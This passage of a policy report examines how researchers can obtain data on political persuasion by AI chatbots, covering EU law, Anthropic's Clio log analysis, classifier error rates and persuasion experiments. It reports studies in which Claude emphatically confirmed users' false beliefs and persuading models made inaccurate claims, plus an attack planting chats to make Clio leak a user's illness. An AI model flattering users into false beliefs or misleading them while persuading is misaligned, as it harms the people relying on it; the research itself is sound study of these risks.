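Unlike the UK and the US, the EU gives researchers a legal right to data access that they can use now, although its coverage of AI is improvised. Bruns notes that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services, which is why the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Rights in force under the DSA | Power to make regulations, not yet used | No federal right; PATA is a bill |
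| Who may ask | Independent researchers for public data; vetted researchers for non-public data | Nobody yet; regulations could admit anyone whose research is not on a service's behalf | Nobody yet; under the 2023 version of PATA, researchers at US universities and non-profits |
| What they may get | Public data, and specified non-public data such as exposure logs and test results | Information for research into online safety, with the details left to regulations | Under PATA, data for approved projects; under the California AI laws, only what companies or the state publish |
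| Who decides | The company for public data; a Digital Services Coordinator for non-public data | Ofcom or another body that the government chooses | Under PATA, the NSF, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |
| Whether AI services are covered | ChatGPT, as a search engine | Chatbots that search the internet or let users share content | PATA is aimed at social media; state AI laws require reports but give researchers no right to request data |

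## Whether access laws reach conversations with AI chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large service under the DSA, the first AI chatbot to be designated. If the designation covers everything people discuss with ChatGPT, vetted researchers will be able to request records of political conversations. If it covers only answers that draw on a web search, researchers could be unable to request data on much of the persuasion.

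### Why the Commission called ChatGPT a search engine

Under the DSA, a search engine lets people enter queries on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

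Classifying a chatbot as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is defensible. Lorente and Gardhouse (*Between search and platform*, 2026) cite a recital in the EU's AI Act under which a chatbot can serve as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. The media lawyer Tobias Mast (*Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, 2026) relies on the words "in any format" in the DSA's definition, but adds that the DSA was built for services that carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot also writes its own. Szczepanski (*ChatGPT under the DSA*, 2026) objects more strongly that a law on the public circulation of content could become a tool for supervising private conversations. As of February 2026, no court had applied the definition to generative AI (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026).

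OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. The average was 120.4 million six months earlier, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods.

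The extra duties, including researcher access, begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports gave the end of November, which is three months after the designation instead of four.

### Whether the designation covers the whole chat

ChatGPT's software now determines when a question needs a web search, so users no longer have to switch on a search mode. Suppose a voter in Lyon asks who is standing for president, and ChatGPT searches the web and lists the candidates with links. The voter then says that rent is their main worry and asks who would help most, and ChatGPT compares the candidates using the pages it has already found. When the voter asks whether a vote for a small party would be wasted, ChatGPT answers without searching. This answer may affect the vote more than the other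 two, although it is the one that least resembles a search result.

On a narrow reading, the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request to name local candidates should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. OpenAI's user figures fit this reading, since they count only people who use search.

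The Commission has also designated parts of other apps. It designated Snapchat for its social networking features but not its messaging (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). WhatsApp qualified through the 51.7 million users of Channels, its public broadcasting feature (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

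These comparisons are imperfect because Snapchat only carries private messages between two people, while OpenAI's model generates the replies in a ChatGPT conversation. Privacy is therefore a good reason to protect what the user typed, but a weaker one for shielding the company's own output.

The broader reading starts from Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be a related system. The argument then runs as follows:

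1. The chat function is closely connected to the search function, because one model runs both and carries information from one to the other.
2. OpenAI must therefore assess the risks that chat poses to elections.
3. Vetted researchers may request data to study the risks that Article 34 covers.
4. They can therefore request data about chat, even if the Commission designated only search.

The first step is the most open to dispute. If it fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine can still argue that researchers may ask about the model, because its design and training also affect which sources ChatGPT selects and cites when it does search. Researchers couldn't use this argument to get records of the Lyon voter's third question.

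The narrow reading would also let OpenAI influence how much it has to disclose. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If every prompt had that chance independently, someone who sent ten prompts in a month would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.54¹⁰) of triggering at least one search. Nearly all regular users would count as search users, but 54% of their prompts would fall outside the designation. Real users vary more than this, and some only want help with code. If OpenAI adjusted the model to search less often, the share of conversations open to researchers would fall, and users might hardly notice.

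The broader reading therefore seems better, because the law mentions related systems and because nobody can cleanly divide a conversation like the Lyon voter's, but the question is not settled. The Commission had not published its full decision when Mast commented in early September, and MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked whether search and chat are one service or two. Coimisiún na Meán may have to answer first, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin.

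### What counts as public on a chatbot

Researchers who don't go through a regulator can still claim publicly accessible data, but most of ChatGPT's answers exist only in one person's account.

A few things on ChatGPT are plainly public. Paying users can create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents, and list them for anyone to find. Lorente and Gardhouse compare these to posts on a social network. Researchers could look for custom GPTs that promote a political party, although the listing may not show their instructions. Shared conversations are less clearly public. Anyone with the link can open one, but ChatGPT has no public directory of them, so Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they don't count as published. A researcher who finds such a link on Reddit can read that chat but would have a weak claim to a list of all other shared conversations.

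On 24 August, OpenAI began showing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to users on the free and cheapest plans in 31 European markets. It will have to publish an archive of these advertisements with the main criteria used to target them. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include the hints because they would reveal whether a company can ask to advertise to someone describing symptoms or a failing relationship. OpenAI may resist, since the law refers to advertisements aimed at groups of users, but a hint describes a topic.

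Researchers could also argue that ChatGPT's answers are public, like Google's results, because anyone can ask the question. If regulators agreed, eligible researchers could collect answers automatically even if OpenAI's terms prohibited it, since the Commission's view is that the right covers scraping. This would make outside testing much safer legally, but researchers still couldn't see what ChatGPT had told anyone else.

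### A sample request about voting questions

Researchers have to get exposure data through the regulator, under Article 40(4). Suppose a team wants to know how often ChatGPT gave voters one-sided answers before France's presidential election in April 2027. It counts an answer as one-sided if the user asked a neutral question about how to vote and the reply argued for only one candidate or party. The team describes the risk as a service steering voters on a large scale while its owner presents it as politically neutral.

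The team asks for weekly totals rather than conversations. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that access to OpenAI's data will be subject to safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets. The team therefore has to justify each data field separately.

| Field | Is it necessary? | Privacy | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week and country | Yes, to compare France with countries that have no election | Low risk in large countries; merge weeks in small ones | Little to protect |
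| Model version | Yes, because a new model could explain a sudden change | No personal data | Could reveal unreleased models; replace their names with codes |
| Conversations with a voting question, and the number of people who had them | Yes; without the second number, a few heavy users could look like a large audience | Withhold any total based on fewer than 100 people | Usage by country is sensitive, but OpenAI already publishes an EU total |
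| One-sided answers, and the candidate each favoured | Yes, this is the subject of the study | The answer may echo the user's own politics, so small totals are risky | A company can't easily call its public answers secret |
| Whether the user asked for one side | Yes; a campaign speech written on request is not evidence of bias | Software must read the prompt, but the team needs only a yes or no | Little to protect |
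| Whether ChatGPT searched the web | Yes, to separate answers that even the narrow reading covers | Low risk in totals | Could reveal how the product works; give one rate per version |
| Hidden instructions on political topics, with dates of changes | Useful for explaining a change, but the rates can be measured without them | No personal data | The hardest field to obtain; offer to read them under a confidentiality agreement |

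The search field keeps the request from failing entirely if OpenAI persuades the regulator that chat is outside the designation, because the team can still get the rates for answers that used search. The team should ask for the hidden instructions in a separate part of the request, so that a dispute over them need not delay the totals.

OpenAI's best objection may be that the totals don't exist, because it might never have rated its answers by this definition. The team could instead ask for the underlying conversations and rate them in a secure environment, but that would intrude far more on users' privacy. The request for totals therefore protects users best but is the easiest to refuse. OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias, and AI developers already sort their conversation logs by subject, so the team should first ask for whatever records that monitoring has produced.

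An automatic rating also makes mistakes, which matter a great deal when one-sided answers are rare. Let r be the true share of one-sided answers, s the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of balanced answers it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose 2% of answers are one-sided, the software catches 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The reported rate is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5%, more than double the truth, and almost two thirds of the flagged answers are balanced. If a new model doubled the true rate to 4%, the reported rate would rise only to 6.1%. The team can correct for this by calculating

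r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

but it needs to know s and f, preferably for each language. Somebody has to read a random sample of real answers to measure them. The team should therefore add one item to its request: permission to check perhaps 2,000 conversations, without names, in a secure environment.

Timing is also a problem. If the team applied on the first working day of January 2027 and the regulator took its full 80 working days, the decision would come around the end of April. Lorente and Gardhouse report that OpenAI keeps temporary chats, which users choose when they don't want a history, for 30 days. Most temporary chats from the campaign would be gone by then. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the surviving records would underrepresent political conversations.

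### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly, while the DSA would reach chatbots through its rules on search engines. Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act addressing risks in the model and the DSA addressing the service as people use it. Persuasion depends heavily on how people use a chatbot, and the AI Act gives outsiders the least access to data about that use.

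The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk, and the leading chatbots' models exceed that level. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show compliance another way.

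Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions long exchanges and influence that people can't detect, which suits chatbots well. But "strategic" may exclude a model that slants millions of answers because of an accident in training. The evaluations also mainly measure what a model can do, so a developer could complete them without learning how often its users encountered manipulation.

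The code requires a developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model for these risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further testing, including access to a version with few safeguards.

This kind of access could allow good experiments. An evaluator might recruit 1,000 volunteers, let the model argue with them and measure how many change their minds. However, the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and gives them a model to test. It does not have to give them conversation logs, so they can estimate how persuasive the model is but not how many users it has tried to persuade.

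The AI Office sees most of the results. Developers send it a report on each model, with the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. They publish a summary only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The Commission can also order its own evaluation and appoint independent experts. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines.

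The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. If a developer turns down a university team as an evaluator, the team can't ask a national regulator to order access, and confidentiality rules cover the information sent to the AI Office. The Act resembles the British system, in which Ofcom can demand information from companies but researchers can't.

### Chatbots without a designation of their own

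ChatGPT joined only two other designated search engines, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The Commission's list did not include Claude, Meta AI or the separate apps for Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Mast expects chatbots with similar search functions to be designated too once they pass 45 million users. Until then, researchers have no right under Article 40 to data about political conversations with Claude, although Anthropic has published more about such conversations than the law would require.

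An assistant built into a designated service is treated as part of that service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been integrated into a social network, "as Grok is". In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under X's existing designation. AlgorithmWatch's request for data on AI Overviews likewise relies on the designation of Google Search. A recital in the AI Act supports this approach. Under it, regulators should presume that a company has met the matching AI Act duties if it manages an embedded model's risks under the DSA, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

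Researchers' access rights may therefore depend on where someone used the chatbot. Grok's replies to posts on X are public, and X's designation covers them. If someone asked the same question in the separate Grok app, researchers might not have access to the record. The status of Meta AI in WhatsApp is less clear, because WhatsApp was designated on the basis of Channels, while people talk to the assistant in private chats.

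Companion chatbots could remain outside these rules no matter how many users they have. An app that never searches the web is not a search engine, and it is probably not a platform either unless users can publish things on it, such as characters they have designed. Yet people confide in companion chatbots for months, which gives these apps more opportunity to persuade than a chatbot that someone consults once about an election.

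## Conversation logs analysed by the AI developers themselves

AI developers have too many chats for their staff to read, so they can have AI models read the chats and pass on only labels, counts and summaries. This also helps protect users' privacy. The results cover millions of ordinary conversations, but outsiders can rarely check the results.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's system for this is called Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a random sample of conversations into group descriptions. Suppose one conversation in the sample comes from a voter who asked Claude to compare two candidates for mayor of her town. Clio would process it in five steps:

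1. Extraction. A small, cheap model reads the chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The model has to leave out names, so its answer might be "compare two candidates in a local election". Simple programs record other attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. Grouping. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, which puts the voter's chat with others about local elections.
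3. Minimum size. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Summary. A larger model reads a sample of answers from the group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Privacy check. Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information.

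An analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the voter's chat. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so expense is no longer a good reason not to study the logs.

A small number of authorised Anthropic employees read some of the chats that may break the company's rules. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, so staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic monitored election-related chats before the 2024 US elections and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

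### What Anthropic's tests of Clio cover

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Staff also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found identifying information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

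These are good results, but they mainly show that Clio can tell what a conversation is about. An auditor of persuasion needs to know how the chatbot behaved, for example whether it flattered the user or argued for one side. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for judgments about behaviour, because the original tests did not cover them.

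Clio also tends to exaggerate problems. Its instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, and Claude usually finds a fault when asked for one. Clio may put simple agreement with a user in a group labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these groups to measure how common a harm is.

Conversations that cover several topics cause a different error, because Clio puts each conversation in a single group. About 10% of conversations on Claude's website and apps are like this. If someone spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks how to vote, Clio may group the whole conversation under spreadsheets.

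Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour has serious consequences. If a group needs at least 50 conversations and the sample contains 250,000, a harm that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations would be too rare to form a group, even if Clio classified every case the same way. A persuasion campaign aimed at one small town would almost certainly not appear in the results. Allowing smaller groups would put users' privacy at greater risk, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

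### Claude conversations that may distort beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio for the developer study closest to persuasion harm. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and looked for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion: the chat could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms a delusion.
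- Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings describe the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did.

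Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower limit, since people who realise their mistake may never return to tell the chatbot.

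Users typically arrived with a suspicion or a hope, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and they built on the confirmation. Claude seldom invented the false belief, so an auditor who searched only for new claims from the chatbot would miss most of these cases.

Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, so training a model on user approval could make the problem worse. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the problem grew more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the model, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

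The check on the classifier was rather lenient. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the rating that matters most here. The screening model also discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues caution that their rates are not precise estimates. They published their prompts, so other developers can repeat the analysis.

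### How classifier errors distort a rare harm

A classifier can be right about nearly every chat and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 chats. A detector catches 90% of the harmful chats (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 chats, the results would be:

| | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | Total |
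|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged chats, about 8%, are true cases. A developer that published the share of flagged chats would report a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a detector when the harm is rare. This detector is right about 99.0% of all chats, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%.

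Outsiders could correct the headline rate with the formula used earlier for one-sided answers, but they would need a very precise false-positive rate. If it were really 0.9% instead of 1%, the same 1,089 flags would imply that 0.21% of chats were harmful, double the true rate. At 1.1%, they would imply a negative number of harmful chats. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to read and label about

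1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 38,000 harmless chats.

If they read only 200 and found two false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

Reading only the flagged chats would take less work. Someone who read all 1,089 would find the 90 true cases but would learn nothing about the ten that the detector missed.

The same problem affects the 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of conversations as severe, about two thirds of the reported cases would be false. Agreement to within one level in 95% of test cases can't rule this out.

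A developer that reports how often a harm occurs should therefore publish the four inner counts from a table like the one above, based on chats that people have labelled. It should also explain how it chose those chats and give separate results for each major language. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the human labels unless some of them could read a sample of the chats.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT, in logs and in an experiment

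*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined log analysis with a randomised trial, because logs alone rarely show cause. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied loneliness and dependence, but its methods would also suit research on political persuasion.

For the log analysis, the team wrote 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to check conversations for one feature, such as the user seeming lonely or ChatGPT using a pet name. OpenAI ran them on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this small group, and could also hide people who are unusually exposed to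 persuasion.

OpenAI also linked each person's conversations over time and matched them to that person's survey answers. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional behaviour in their chats, although this comparison could include only about 400 people. OpenAI could use the same design to ask users about a ballot measure and compare their answers with what ChatGPT had told them. Clio's separate random samples don't allow this, because they don't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

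For the trial, the team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days. Participants agreed to let researchers analyse their individual chats and used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned each participant to text only, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. The heaviest users socialised less and became more dependent on ChatGPT, but they had chosen how much to use it. Participants who started with less social contact tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

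In an early sample of 398,707 logged conversations, most classifiers detected emotional behaviour 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. Political logs could be misleading in the same way if people with strong opinions seek out long political conversations.

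More than 60% of the trial's recruits did not finish, which could bias the results if people were more likely to abandon some versions of ChatGPT than others. Voice users reported less loneliness and dependence than text users, but only after the team adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT. The version people received may have affected that time, so the adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups would be.

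### Outside questions, run on Anthropic's computers

The three outside groups that studied Anthropic's usage data in 2026 chose their own questions for Clio. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders.

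Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. For each group, Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and its staff checked every group description before handing over the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse them and submit a first draft.

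The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and it explained these changes. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading. The exact data the researchers received is now public.

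Anthropic still had a good deal of control. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on what to share. Wagner described the 2020 election studies as "independence by permission", and the phrase fits this programme too, although outsiders could choose what to ask.

None of the three studies was about persuasion. Stanford found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They usually adapted Claude's answers instead of using them word for word. Oxford's early results show that users were more positive when Claude was warm, but cheerful users may also have drawn warmer replies.

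A persuasion researcher could use the same process to ask whether Claude argued for one side of a political question and whether the user asked it to. The possible answers should include "nothing notable", so that Claude doesn't have to find a problem in every chat. The researcher would learn only how many conversations fitted each answer.

WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's logs, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude chats, so testing there did not solve the problem of checking labels. OpenAI also used WildChat to check the labels behind its published usage figures. GPT-5-mini assigns those labels to ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI compared the model's labels with human judgments on WildChat, so the error rates could be quite different on ChatGPT conversations.

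| Analysis | Who wrote the questions | Check on the labels | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The authors | Human ratings | Two of the four authors worked outside Anthropic |
| Phang and colleagues | The authors | A small set of internal examples; comparison with users' survey answers | MIT researchers were co-authors and helped run the trial |
| OpenAI's usage figures | OpenAI | Human labels on WildChat | They can use the published figures |
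| Anthropic's 2026 programme | The outside groups, with technical help | Trial runs on WildChat | They received descriptions and counts, never conversations |

OpenAI has also planned a programme for outside researchers. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would lead the programme and that proposals were due on 5 July 2026. The website's report did not specify how the programme would protect users' privacy.

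### Whether Clio's results protect users

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the data it planned to release. After two weeks they had identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source software project.

Their test left out attackers who add their own conversations to the logs. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) examined that threat in *CLIOPATRA*, using invented medical chats and their own copy of Clio. Planted conversations made the system reveal a particular person's illness in up to 65% of cases, though the attack worked less often in larger samples.

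Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real service because an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when a study was taking place, and enough of those chats would have to end up in a random sample of an enormous number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's details in advance. They want formal privacy guarantees, which Tamkin and colleagues considered hard to apply to written descriptions.

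The risk seems small for the data already released, but it will grow as more people take part. Anthropic could reduce it by keeping the sampling dates secret from the researchers too.

### Privacy and commercial tracking

Developers have good reasons not to hand over raw logs. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found that removing personal details from each message does not protect privacy enough on its own. People's ChatGPT histories were about as useful for inferring facts about them as their Google Search and YouTube histories. Even CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), which called for companies to share usage data with researchers, warned that direct access to chat logs could seriously harm privacy.

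Some chatbot companies are much less careful with commercial tracking. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded what their browser sent to other companies. Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the conversation's web address or an identifier for it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both sides of the chat to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors do on a website.

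ChatGPT shared a conversation identifier with outside companies, while Claude shared an identifier and a keyword from the prompt, which appeared in the page title. Neither sent the full conversation. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. Private chat modes, where available, greatly reduced tracking. The researchers tested only one prompt in one browser, and what the receiving companies did with the information is unknown.

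These findings weaken a blanket privacy objection to researcher access from any company that sends conversation text to an analytics service. Such a company could stop the tracking and still give approved researchers limited access in a secure environment. The findings don't justify giving researchers the same data, however, because users who never agreed to commercial tracking haven't agreed to research either, and a full archive of someone's chats reveals far more than a conversation identifier.

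A US court has already ordered a much larger disclosure. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objections to giving news organisations 20 million ChatGPT logs for a copyright case. Identifying details are supposed to be removed from the logs, but Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* describes serious concerns about users' privacy. Researchers could check a developer's classifier with far fewer chats. Even the demanding test of a 1% false-positive rate would need only about 38,000 chats, roughly one for every 500 logs in the court case.

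## Testing AI models without the developer's data

Outsiders can study a chatbot without its developer's logs by running their own tests. They can have it argue with volunteers, send it scripted messages and grade the replies, or use it on people who don't know about the test. These tests are more independent than a developer's analysis of its own logs, but they can't show what the chatbot has told its actual users.

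### Persuasion experiments with recruited people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and end. In between, most talked to one of 19 AI models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

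The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them 15.9 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, while telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

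In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors may be a side effect of efforts to increase persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An auditor who looked only for emotional manipulation would miss these errors.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

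The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported his rival, Mark Carney. This difference includes the influence of both chatbots. The pro-Poilievre chatbot gained him 7.2 points compared with participants' earlier answers, or 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts.

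*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, the researchers had four models argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The conversations raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In a second test, on the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment. In November, they tested newer models without an advertisement group. The direct evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements therefore covers only one issue and four models, and the conversations probably took longer than the video.

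Chen and colleagues had found earlier models about as persuasive as advertisements.

| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect of a conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement | 36% to 42% left after a month, for the model GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference | About a third left after a month |
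| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% left after five weeks |
| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* | 19,145 | Roughly 12 to 20 percentage points more support for the model's side | Not measured |

A model's persuasiveness ranking can depend on its instructions. In the November test, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models when the researchers told it only to persuade, with an effect of 20.4 percentage points. When they told it to rely on information, its effect fell to 11.0 points and it ranked last. The estimates are imprecise, but a company that wanted its model to look safe could test it with the instructions that made it less persuasive.

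All these experiments measure how a model can affect participants when someone tells it to persuade them. They don't measure real-world use, in which people decide whether to discuss politics with a chatbot and can leave whenever they like. Vargiu and Nai add that people outside an experiment hear many competing messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, including the cost of getting voters to talk to it, compared with $100 using traditional methods. However, traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

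### Scripted audits of chatbots

A scripted audit tests how a chatbot behaves when nobody has told it to persuade. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and conspiracy theories. They compared the public chat product with OpenAI's API, which most researchers use because they can automate it.

Each test followed four steps:

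1. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and opened with one of 14 messages. In one of them, the user asked why contracts for vaccines were so secretive.
2. ChatGPT replied. In the tests of the chat product, a research assistant copied the messages back and forth by hand.
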